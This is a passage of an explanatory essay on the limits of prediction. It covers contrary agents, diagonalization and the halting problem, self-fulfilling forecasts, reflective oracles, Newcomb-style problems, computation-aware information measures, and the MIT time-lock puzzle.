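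A polynomial-time factoring method might still be too slow. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that takes n¹⁰ steps for a number of n bits. For a 2,048-bit number, only slightly longer than Clara's, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ (2¹¹⁰) steps, which would take 41 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives a similar figure, 2¹¹² steps, for breaking a key of that length by factoring it with existing methods. Discovering the n¹⁰ method would answer a major question about factoring, but Clara couldn't finish the computation in time, so she would still give the agent a 50% chance of turning left.

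## Can an agent defeat a predictor that lacks nothing?

Suppose Dora has everything that Anna, Boris and Clara lack. She knows the factoring rule, she can see that the card is 8633, and she has worked out that 8633 is 89 × 97. She predicts that the agent will turn right, and it does.

Now suppose she has to write her prediction, "left" or "right", on a slip of paper and show it to a different agent, which then turns the other way. She knows exactly how this agent works, but whatever she writes will be wrong. This agent is a *contrary agent*, one that learns or works out what someone has predicted and does something else.

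Contrary agents, which do the opposite of what they are predicted to do, are easy to build. They seem to be a problem for Laplace's vast intelligence, which ought to get every prediction right in a deterministic world.

### Scriven's argument

Dora could avoid the problem by keeping her prediction to herself. Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that secrecy wouldn't always help. Scriven's contrary agent knows what information the predictor has and can compute everything this information implies about its choice before it has to choose. It repeats the predictor's calculation, finds the prediction and does something else.

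Suppose the predictor's information implies that the agent will choose a certain option. The agent can see this too, so it chooses another. The information then implies something false, so some of it must be false. Therefore true information, however complete, can't imply any particular choice. Scriven concluded that even a deterministic world can contain choices that nobody could predict, though somebody could explain them afterwards.

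It doesn't help the predictor to expect this and reverse the prediction. As Lewis and Richardson explained in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the agent duplicates the predictor's whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final prediction.

Scriven uses an experiment to answer the further doubt that anyone could always do the opposite of a well-informed prediction. A poorly informed predictor guesses aloud which way Scriven will turn his head, and Scriven turns it the other way. A perfectly informed predictor would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has a 50% chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024. Scriven can therefore almost certainly defy even a perfectly informed predictor whose prediction he hears, but the experiment doesn't show that he could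 work out a prediction kept secret from him.

### Both have to finish

Lewis and Richardson thought Scriven's argument failed because it assumed that the predictor and the agent could both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. They call this assumption the *Compatibility Premise*. For the agent's choice to be unpredictable in principle, the predictor must have enough computing power to finish the prediction, or her failure shows only that she needed a better computer. The agent must also have enough to duplicate her calculation. But the predictor has to predict the result of the agent's calculation, so the more calculating either one does, the more the other needs to do.

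They illustrate it with two diagrams. In each, a point's height represents how much calculation the predictor can do, and its distance to the right represents how much the agent can do. The predictor finishes in a region towards the top, and the agent finishes in a region towards the right. In the first diagram, these regions overlap in the upper right corner, where both can do a lot of calculation, and Scriven's argument works there. In the second, the regions don't overlap, so at every point at least one of the two fails to finish.

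For example, suppose the predictor and the agent can each finish only by running the other's entire calculation and then taking at least one more step. A predictor with 1,000 steps can predict an agent that uses 900, and an agent with 1,100 steps can work out her prediction and do something else. But they can't both finish, because each would have to take more steps than the other. If only the predictor finishes, the agent never learns the prediction, and it comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, she has to guess.

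So for every predictor there is an agent that defeats her, and for every agent there is a predictor who succeeds. Scriven needed a single agent that defeats every predictor, but that doesn't follow, just as every whole number has a larger one but no number is larger than all of them. Lewis and Richardson point out that ordinary language is ambiguous here. "Both can do enough to finish" might mean that each can outdo any given opponent, which is harmless, or that both can finish against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise.

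If Scriven lets the agent calculate for as long as it needs, the predictor can do the same. If either ever finished, the other could finish later, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Even if it were possible, an agent that calculated forever would never make the choice that the predictor was supposed to predict.

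This seems to me a decisive reply to Scriven's version, but it works only because Scriven's agent has to calculate the prediction. It doesn't apply to Dora's agent, which just reads the prediction.

### Showing the prediction to the agent

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put the prediction in plain view. A predictor must print 0 or 1 at a fixed time. A device then reads the printout and, at a later time, outputs 0 or 1 itself. If P is the prediction and A is the device's action, a correct prediction requires P = A. But the device is built so that A = not-P. Together, these give

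P = not-P,

which has no solution. One simple device therefore does defeat every predictor who has to show it the prediction, however powerful she is.

Rummens and Cuypers argue that speed is irrelevant. Earlier writers had imagined a race in which the predictor secretly corrects her prediction, the agent discovers the correction, and so on, until the faster one wins. Fixing the time of the printout rules out such a race, because the device then needs only enough time to read one digit and reverse it. Without a fixed time, a fast predictor could win by waiting until the device had no time left to react, but that would hardly count as a prediction.

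They are right about a device that reads the prediction. But I think they go too far in saying that it makes no real difference to the structure if the agent works out the prediction instead. Such an agent needs enough computing power to duplicate the predictor's work, so Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies to it.

Even when the device can read the printout, the predictor can know what will happen. Suppose she always prints 0 when she can't find a correct answer. She and anyone else who knows this can work out that the device will output 1. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that she can store this correct answer in her memory, as long as she doesn't reveal it. Dora can likewise write "right" on the slip while knowing that the agent will turn left.

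Dora faces none of the three obstacles. The slip is one of the agent's observations, and the agent's policy is to turn right if the slip reads "left" and left if it reads "right". Dora knows both responses, and she knows what is on the slip because she wrote it. She fails because she has to write down the turn the agent will make after seeing the slip, and the agent makes the opposite turn whichever word she writes.

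Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) gives a similar explanation in terms of causes. The prediction is among the causes of the event, so a predictor would have to predict her own prediction before she could make it. Ismael calls the influence of a prediction on its subject an *interference effect*. These effects are negligible when predicting tides, but they matter for elections and stock markets.

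Interference can also guarantee that a prediction succeeds. Ismael imagines asking a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. If we instead ask whether the answer is "yes", either answer would be correct.

Philosophers still disagree about what this means for Laplace. Ismael argues that nobody inside the universe could have the information his intelligence needs. A list of past events fixes the future only if the list is complete, and someone inside the universe could collect facts forever without knowing that it was complete. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, prefers Ismael's 2016 answer, that laws of nature are only patterns in everything that ever happens. The laws would then depend partly on what the device is going to do, so nobody could know them for certain beforehand.

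Dorst also explains why it isn't enough to say that measurements are never perfectly precise. We could build a device that turns on a green light whenever a lever is anywhere within a wide range, and small measurement errors wouldn't affect a prediction of what it does. Dora already has all the information that matters, so limits on knowledge can't explain why she fails.

### The halting problem

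An agent can also learn a prediction by containing a copy of the predictor. The program D in the time hierarchy theorem uses this method to defeat predictors that are too fast. In 1936 Alan Turing used it to defeat predictors with no time limit.

Turing's *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always gets this right. We can then write a program R that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If it would, R loops forever, and otherwise R stops.

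When R is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

This kind of argument is called *diagonalization*, after the diagonal of a table. The table has a row for every program and a column for every program's text, and each cell shows whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. The diagonal cells show whether each program stops when given its own text. R does the opposite of what each diagonal cell shows, so its row would differ from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on. So R can't be in the table, even though the table includes every program.

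Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, apply the argument to an agent that, like D, runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. They conclude that a predictor that never makes mistakes must run forever on this agent. The agent then runs forever too, as in Lewis and Richardson's second diagram.

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that undecidability like this is the root of all the puzzles about contrary agents. Rummens disagrees, because in some of these puzzles everyone can work out what will happen. In Dora's case, for example, anyone can tell which way the agent will turn after it reads the slip.

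Diagonalization also limits what a program can learn from experience. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable sequence. Given a program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. We run the program on the bits so far, add whichever bit it gives the lower probability, and repeat.

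Suppose Anna predicts an agent's turns with a learning program, and the agent runs a copy of that program and always does the opposite of what the copy predicts. The agent follows a fixed rule only slightly longer than Anna's program, but her program could watch a million turns without learning the rule. A different program might learn it easily.

Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long, so no short program can learn every computable sequence. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's method, because the method isn't computable and so no agent can run a copy of it.

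### Announcements that come true

People often react to predictions less stubbornly than Dora's agent does. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast even if publishing it changes how people vote.

Suppose that if a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, her actual share will be

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p.

Suppose fewer people vote for a candidate when her prospects look better, so that her share of the vote is 0.6 minus 0.2 times the share a pollster announces. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 48%. If the pollster announces 48%, she gets 50.4%, and if 50.4%, she gets 49.92%. These figures approach 50%, and an announcement of exactly 50% is correct, because 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

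A *fixed point* of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged, as f does with 0.5. Simon's argument works for any continuous f, meaning one with no jumps. The actual share can't be below 0% when the announcement is 0%, or above 100% when the announcement is 100%, so a continuous curve between those two ends must somewhere meet the line on which the announced and actual shares are equal.

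Scriven objected that a small change in the forecast may cause a jump in the vote. Suppose 55% of voters prefer a candidate, but 10% of the electorate will desert her if a poll shows her winning. She gets 55% if the pollster announces 50% or less, and 45% if the pollster announces more than 50%, so no announcement is correct. If only 3% would desert her, she would still get 52%, and the pollster could correctly announce that figure.

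Scriven also pointed out that Simon's pollster, unlike the voters, knows how they would have voted without a forecast and how a forecast changes their votes. A single rich opponent who found out both could spoil the result.

Rummens and Cuypers write the general problem as P = f(P) and suggest that it usually has no solution. That seems too pessimistic for quantities that can vary smoothly, such as vote shares. Dora's agent is like an electorate of one, where the candidate's share can only be 0% or 100%, so no intermediate share can be a fixed point.

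### Predicting a probability

Dora might do better if she could write down a probability. Scriven thought a contrary agent could defeat this kind of prediction too. If the predictor says the agent will choose from a certain group of options r% of the time, the agent can choose from that group (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails when r is 50. If Dora writes "50% left", an agent that follows Scriven's rule will go left with a probability of 50%, as she predicted.

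The agent can defeat the predictor only if its behaviour changes discontinuously with the probability she predicts. For example, it could always turn left if she gives "left" a probability below 50%, and always turn right otherwise. Even a prediction of 50% fails, because the agent then turns right for certain.

An agent can also choose at random just to be hard to predict, as Bob's robot did in rock-paper-scissors. If there are n options and the predictor can't see the draw, it is right 1/n of the time. Scriven gives the example of a country whose missile defences have a 75% chance of stopping an attack if they are all at the right city. That chance falls to 37.5% if the enemy picks one of two cities at random, and to 15% if it picks one of five. An agent that duplicated the prediction and then did something else would fool the predictor every time, but with many options this is only slightly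 better than choosing at random. Lewis and Richardson add that a random choice is only as unpredictable as whatever produces it, so it can't show that human behaviour is unpredictable in some special way.

Randomness can also keep a predictor from being defeated. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability above 50%?" The programs can toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the stated number, and no if it is below that number and the program always finishes. If the probability equals the stated number, the oracle can answer at random.

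A program might try to defeat the oracle by asking whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then doing the opposite. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 50%, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time, making q 0. If q were below 50%, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making q 1. So q must be 50%. The program can't exploit the oracle because it receives only a random yes or no, not the probability behind it.

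Reflective oracles aren't computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce successive guesses that approach the oracle's answer probabilities, though it can't determine when the guesses are close enough. Leike and colleagues also prove that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, because the random answers leave out too much information.

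A logical inductor can handle a contrary agent without using an oracle. Suppose that on each day n, the agent looks at the inductor's price for "the agent turns left on day n", then turns left if the price is below 50 cents and right otherwise. If the price kept settling at 40 cents, each share would pay $1, and a trader could make unlimited profits by buying shares. If it kept settling at 60 cents, a trader could profit by selling them. So the price approaches 50 cents.

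The agent still makes a definite turn every day, depending on which side of 50 cents the price falls. But the price gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from which side it is on, because traders' orders must change continuously with the price. The share of days on which the agent turns left keeps returning close to 50%. If the agent used a threshold of 80 cents instead, the price would approach 80 cents.

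### Two agents that learn about each other

The agents discussed so far have reacted to a predictor that doesn't react to them. When two agents are learning to predict each other, each has to predict behaviour that depends on its own.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about players who repeat the same game and always make the best move according to their beliefs. The players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each one's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a broad set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

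Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a list of strategies that each cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, her best response is also on the list. But if we add "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, her best response is sometimes not on the list. A list of all computable strategies has a similar problem, because a player who reasons perfectly about all of them usually has to do something no program can do.

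In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some games, rational players can't learn to predict each other at all. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains the result with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't.

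Suppose each payoff changes by a small random amount, which can be any real number in some range. A rational player will toss her coin only if she expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. The random changes make the probability of an exact tie zero, so both players choose definite moves. If they had learned to predict each other, the player who was about to lose would switch. So either they haven't learned to predict each other or they aren't acting rationally on what they have learned.

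Leike and colleagues avoid this by using a list of every strategy that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. The list contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the list. Players can ask the oracle about one another without simulating each other in an endless loop. Leike and colleagues prove that players who use *Thompson sampling* come close to an equilibrium even if they don't know the game they are playing. Such a player picks a hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again.

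Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players maximize their expected reward. They prove that such players also come close to an equilibrium if the players know the game. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with roughly equal probability. Each has then learned to predict the other about as well as possible, by giving each side of the coin a 50% chance.

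This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which needs payoffs that can shift by arbitrary real numbers. The newer theory doesn't allow such shifts. The oracle's random answers also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equally good. The solution therefore depends on all the players consulting the same uncomputable oracle, which real players could at best approximate.

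### When it hurts to know the prediction

A player who could see the other player's prediction would always win at matching pennies, but the same ability can cost an agent almost a million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

A predictor sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. If the predictor is reliable, agents that take only the second box get $1,000,000, while agents that take both get $1,000.

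Suppose the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and starts by simulating it. The agent then knows what is in both boxes, and it takes both because that gets it $1,000 more, whatever they contain. Even a weak predictor can work this out, so it leaves the second box empty. A much simpler agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000. Decision theorists call this problem *agent simulates predictor*.

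*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) suggests that the agent should act as a contrary agent towards its own reasoning, to stop itself from learning the prediction too early.

Vladimir_Nesov first applies this to a problem with agents that choose by proving statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent is going to take both boxes, "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true. An agent that proved this statement first might take both boxes because of it, and that choice would make the statement true.

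To prevent this, the agent first searches for proofs, up to a certain length, about its own action. If it finds a proof that it will do something, it does something else. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it will never find such a proof, because it would then act to make the conclusion false. Suppose the useful proofs, such as the one that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, have at most L symbols. A misleading proof of similar length would contradict one of them about the result of taking one box, and the two together would prove that the agent won't take one box. The agent can rule this out by searching all proofs up to slightly more than 2L symbols long.

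The same method might help with a weak predictor. Vladimir_Nesov supposes that the predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box and, if it finds no proof, predicts that the agent will take both. The agent will take both boxes if it can prove within a certain number of steps that the predictor expects it to take one. This rule keeps the agent from proving within that many steps what the predictor has done. The agent may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have expected this, which would be a good reason to take one box.

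Vladimir_Nesov left a formal proof of this as an open problem. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a powerful agent could always prove what the prediction was by simulating the predictor. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the agent would decide before it had taken enough steps to do so. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as predictors, which the post does not fully answer.

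Formal versions of the game show that the agent can succeed if it trusts the predictor without being able to simulate it. In one version, the predictor searches through all proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The agent searches only proofs up to a fixed length, but it uses set theory, which can prove that everything the predictor proves is true. The agent can't complete the predictor's endless search, but it can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box if and only if it does. So it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

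If the agent and the predictor swap methods, the predictor's search has a limit, and the agent can follow it to the end. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

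## Are the three obstacles separate, and can one be exchanged for another?

Anna lacks the agent's rule, Boris lacks the card and Clara lacks the result of a calculation. But who lacks what depends on how we describe the agent. In 1936 Turing showed that a single *universal machine* can do the work of any other machine if its input includes a description of that machine. Ordinary computers work this way. Suppose the factoring agent is a computer that loads the factoring rule, p, from a disk and then reads the card, x. We can say that the agent's procedure f is the factoring rule. We can equally say that its procedure is the computer's fixed circuitry, U, and that both the rule and the card are inputs:

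f(x) = U(p, x).

If U is the procedure, Anna can look it up in a manual, but she doesn't know an input, just like Boris. We can also write the card's number into the program, so that it takes no input, like Soares's search for a proof. Boris then doesn't know the program.

### Memory, learned weights and random bits

The line is even harder to draw for an agent that learns. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple agent that plays video games. A neural network scores each possible action based on the last few screen images. The scores also depend on the network's *weights*, numbers that the agent adjusts before each move using a stored record of recent play. The agent usually takes the highest-scoring action, but with a small probability it picks one at random.

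Suppose a predictor doesn't have an agent's current weights. If we define the procedure as the network with its weights, she lacks the procedure. If we define it as the code the programmers wrote, the weights are part of the agent's memory, and she lacks an input. We could also count the agent's starting weights, everything it has ever seen and every random bit it has used as input. A predictor who has all these records could repeat the training to get the current weights, so she lacks only a computation.

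Random bits can also present any of the three obstacles. If a program generates them from a stored seed, a predictor who knows the seed only has to compute them. Without the seed, the predictor is missing an input, or part of the program if the programmer wrote the seed into the code.

This objection shows that "procedure" and "observations" have no fixed meaning until we choose a description. But once we choose one and keep to it, the remedies differ as much as before. Calling Anna's rule an input doesn't help her find it, and a faster computer still won't reveal Boris's card.

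Part of the distinction doesn't depend on where we draw the line between program and input. If the weights follow from what the predictor already has, she can work them out by thinking. Otherwise, she needs a copy of them.

Separating Anna's problem from Boris's is also useful in practice. Anna can learn from past turns because the rule stays the same from one card to the next, while Boris can learn little from past cards if the dealer shuffles well. It therefore makes sense to count as procedure whatever stays fixed over the period the predictor cares about. For the video game agent, this includes the weights when predicting its next move, but not when predicting a move a year from now.

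### Shares that don't add up

Even when the obstacles are separate, we can't always say how much each contributes. Suppose an agent's builder set a switch inside it by tossing a coin. The agent looks at a lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off. It turns left if the switch and the lamp are both on or both off, and right otherwise. If we write "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the turn depends on the *exclusive-or* of the two bits, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ.

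A predictor who knows the state of neither the switch nor the lamp has one bit of uncertainty about the turn. If she opens the agent and finds that the switch is on, she learns that the agent will turn left if the lamp is on and right if the lamp is off, but she still has one bit of uncertainty. The same is true if she sees the lamp but not the switch. If she sees both, she knows which way the agent will turn.

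So it makes no sense to ask how much of her uncertainty came from not knowing the program, because whichever bit she learns last removes all of it. We could average over the two orders of learning them and assign half a bit to each fact, but that would wrongly suggest that either is useful alone.

The shares can also add up to more than the total uncertainty. Suppose the builder wires the lamp to the switch, so they are always both on or both off, and the agent turns left only if both are on. Looking at either one now removes the whole bit of uncertainty, so the two shares add up to two bits.

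The reasoning about the switch and the lamp can fail for unfinished computations. TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, considers the exclusive-or of two hard, unrelated computations, X and Y, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Learning Y's output helps a predictor with limited time because she can then spend all of it on X, though the earlier reasoning implies that it shouldn't help. In TsviBT's illustration, her probability for the right answer rises from 50% to 80%.

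TsviBT hoped to build a general measure of how informative one computation is about another, but concluded that the idea didn't work as stated. One difficulty is that a predictor powerful enough to compute an answer would learn nothing more about it from other computations.

### Measuring the work behind an answer

Ordinary information theory can't describe what Clara lacks, because it gives her no uncertainty to measure. Other measures take computation into account.

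In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, which measures the computation behind an object. The depth of a string of bits is roughly the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs nearly as short as the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program is little more than a copy of them, and copying is fast.

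The agent's turns on the first million 600-digit cards like Clara's, in numerical order, form a string that a short program could print by factoring every number. With publicly known methods, this would take far longer than the age of the universe. A fast program would apparently have to contain the million answers, which would make it too long to count in measuring depth. So as far as anyone knows, this string is deep. Bennett also showed that a fast program is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one.

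Depth is a property of the string, whoever is looking at it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the predictor instead. They fix a set V of prediction methods that she can use, such as every program that finishes within a day on her computer. Her uncertainty about Y when she sees X, written Hᵥ(Y | X), is the average loss of the best method in V, using the same −log₂ p as for Anna's predictions. The *usable information* in X about Y is how much seeing X reduces her uncertainty:

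Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If V includes every possible method, this is the same as ordinary information.

Suppose a dealer makes a huge pack of cards like Clara's, half of which lead left. With no limit on methods, seeing the card removes all uncertainty about the turn, so it gives one bit of information. If V includes only what a computer can do in a day, no known method does noticeably better than 50%, even with the card. The card then gives almost no usable information, although it still determines the turn. If a quarter of the cards had a prime small enough to find in a day, the cards would give 0.25 bits of usable information on average.

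If the dealer writes the smaller prime beside each number, the usable information rises to one bit. By contrast, no calculation on X can increase the ordinary information X contains about Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which becomes more useful to a reader after decryption, although anyone with unlimited computing power could have read it already. Usable information also depends on direction, since it is easy to work out the card from the primes but hard to work out the primes from the card.

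Usable information is an average over a whole pack. If there is only one card, either "always say left" or "always say right" is a perfect method, so the best method in V leaves no uncertainty even when the card is face down. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which takes the methods that do best on the whole pack and scores them on one card. This score can be negative. For example, if the method that uses the card gives the true turn a probability of 25% and the method that does not use it gives 50%, the score is −1 bit.

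Usable information doesn't distinguish structure that the predictor could learn from details that will always look random to her. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, which is the amount of structure a predictor with that much time can find. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is what still looks random to her.

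A version of the definition covers predicting one thing from another, such as turns from cards. Suppose again that the factoring rule takes 500 bits to write down and the pack has a million cards. Suppose also that nobody can predict the long cards within a day. Ignoring small constants, the figures are as follows.

| Cards | Time limit | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 digits | One day | 500 bits | 0 |
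| 600 digits | One day | About 0 | 1,000,000 bits |
| 600 digits | None | 500 bits | 0 |

With short cards, Anna has to learn the 500 bits. With long cards and a day to work, a predictor who knows the rule does no better than a coin toss, which is Clara's situation. Storing the answers in the program wouldn't help, because each stored turn adds at least one bit to the program's length and removes only one bit from the entropy.

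Finzi and colleagues prove a result like the middle row for cryptographic random number generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long output. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's ordinary entropy is 256 bits. For a predictor limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The result assumes that no polynomial-time method can distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, and nobody has proved that such generators exist.

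### Eighty trillion squarings

A short secret can replace an enormous computation. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a way to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a set time has passed. The puzzle-maker multiplies two secret primes to get a number n, then publishes n and another number, t. The solver starts with a published number, such as 2, and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The final remainder unlocks the message. The puzzle-maker can use the primes to compute that remainder quickly, but the solver has to do every squaring, and extra computers hardly help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

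For example, if n is 77 and t is 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 also knows that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 powers. Since 1,024 is 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is the same as for 2⁴, which is 16. (With numbers this small, anyone would notice the pattern, but with long ones it takes far too long to repeat.)

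In April 1999 Ron Rivest published a puzzle of this kind to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Rivest wanted it to take 35 years to solve. The number n had 2,048 bits, and t was about 80 trillion. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls estimating that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. At that speed the work would have taken more than 800 years, but Rivest assumed that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. On those assumptions, someone who upgraded their computer every year would have finished in about 36 years.

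The Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot found the answer on 15 April 2019, using a processor found in ordinary PCs. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that the computation took three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. The shorter figure means about 780,000 squarings a second, or 260 times Rivest's estimate for 1999. Rivest had expected computers to be only about 22 times faster by 2019. A second team used special hardware and finished on 10 May after two months, at about 15 million squarings a second.

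Fabrot had the procedure and all the inputs, and lacked only the result of the computation. Anyone who knew the prime factors of n could have found the result with about 2,100 squarings, which would have taken less than a second even in 1999. Knowing one of these primes, a number of about 1,024 bits, would have saved him nearly all of the 80 trillion squarings he did. In ordinary information theory, the prime gives the solver no new information, because n already determines it.

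Nobody has proved that the solver needs all those squarings. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that there "seems to be no faster way" for someone without the primes. A fast factoring method would provide a faster way.

They also described delaying a message by encrypting it with keys that trusted people promise to keep secret until a certain date. The reader then lacks a fact instead of a computation. The keepers can break their promise, but if they keep it, the message becomes readable on the right day and nobody has to run a computer for years. A ten-year puzzle that someone starts five years late still takes ten years.

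### Being told the answer

Someone who has done a computation can pass the result on. Fabrot's answer unlocked a message containing a number from which anyone can find the two primes (The Register, 2019). Anyone with that number can now compute in under a second the answer that took Fabrot more than three years.

A stored table does the same for many questions at once. A complete table of the factoring agent's turns on cards like Clara's would need more than 10⁵⁹³ rows, so nobody could store it. But a dealer who makes a billion numbered cards by multiplying primes can write down each turn as she goes, and the list takes up only 125 megabytes. Anyone with the list can predict the agent on those cards without factoring anything.

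The stored result can also be a skill. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, an AI system that learned to play board games at a superhuman level without studying human games. It started with only the rules and a training method, both easy to describe, so ordinary information theory seems to imply that it learned little or nothing. Yet its weights fill a large file, and someone who has them can play well without repeating the training.

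A table is useful only to someone who trusts it. A short proof requires less trust because the reader can check it, as Clara could check the smaller prime.

Without a proof, a report from the dealer is ordinary evidence. Suppose Clara thinks such reports are right 95% of the time, whichever way the agent turns. After hearing "left", she should raise her probability from 50% to 95%, which reduces her uncertainty from one bit to about 0.29 bits. She has learned about a fact of arithmetic by observing another person. TsviBT points out that this can happen whenever the world contains computers running relevant computations, so a theory of information for limited reasoners has to cover observations and calculations together.

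Replacing a missing fact with a computation is harder, because it works only if the fact follows from something the predictor already has. This is why factoring the whole pack didn't show Boris his card.

Encryption can make it unclear which kind of problem Boris has. Suppose someone sends him a picture of his card, encrypted with an ordinary public-key system. Enough computing power would reveal the number, so he now lacks only a computation. If the sender instead combined each bit of the picture with a fresh coin toss by exclusive-or, and kept the tosses secret, no amount of computing would help, because the tosses hide the picture just as the lamp hid the effect of the switch.

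### Code that reveals only what it does

Anna's problem can also turn into a problem of computation. Suppose someone gives her the agent's program, but so scrambled that she can't understand it. She can run it on 8633 and see that it outputs "right". She can do the same for any other card, so she no longer lacks the procedure. But if the program makes an exception for one card, trying that card may be the only way to find out.

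Programmers call this kind of scrambling *obfuscation*. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Alice, who discovers a better way to factor numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses her method to break RSA encryption, without revealing the method.

Barak and colleagues ask for a general obfuscator that would turn any program into a *virtual black box*. The scrambled program must do the same thing as the original, and it can be only polynomially longer and slower. Anything that someone can efficiently work out from its text must also be something she could have worked out efficiently by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. (For inputs of a fixed length, a complete table of outputs would qualify if its size didn't matter.)

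They use two programs to prove that no such obfuscator exists. The first is a lock, like Moore's, that outputs a secret when it receives the right password and zeros otherwise. The second is a tester that takes the text of a program as input, runs that program on the password, and outputs 1 if the secret comes out and 0 if it doesn't.

Someone who has the text of both programs, however scrambled, can run the tester on the lock's text and get a 1. If the lock were a dummy that always output zeros, she would get a 0. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs can't do this, because she doesn't have the lock's text. To tell a real lock from a dummy, she has to guess the password. If the password has 100 random bits, a billion guesses have less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding it.

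So one can learn something from the text that one can't learn from the outputs. Barak and colleagues then combine the lock and the tester into one program with a switch, which shows that even a single program can be impossible to obfuscate. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, they also construct programs whose original text anyone can recover from any working version, but not from the outputs alone. The proofs depend on giving one program to another as data, which is also what made it hard to separate procedure from observations.

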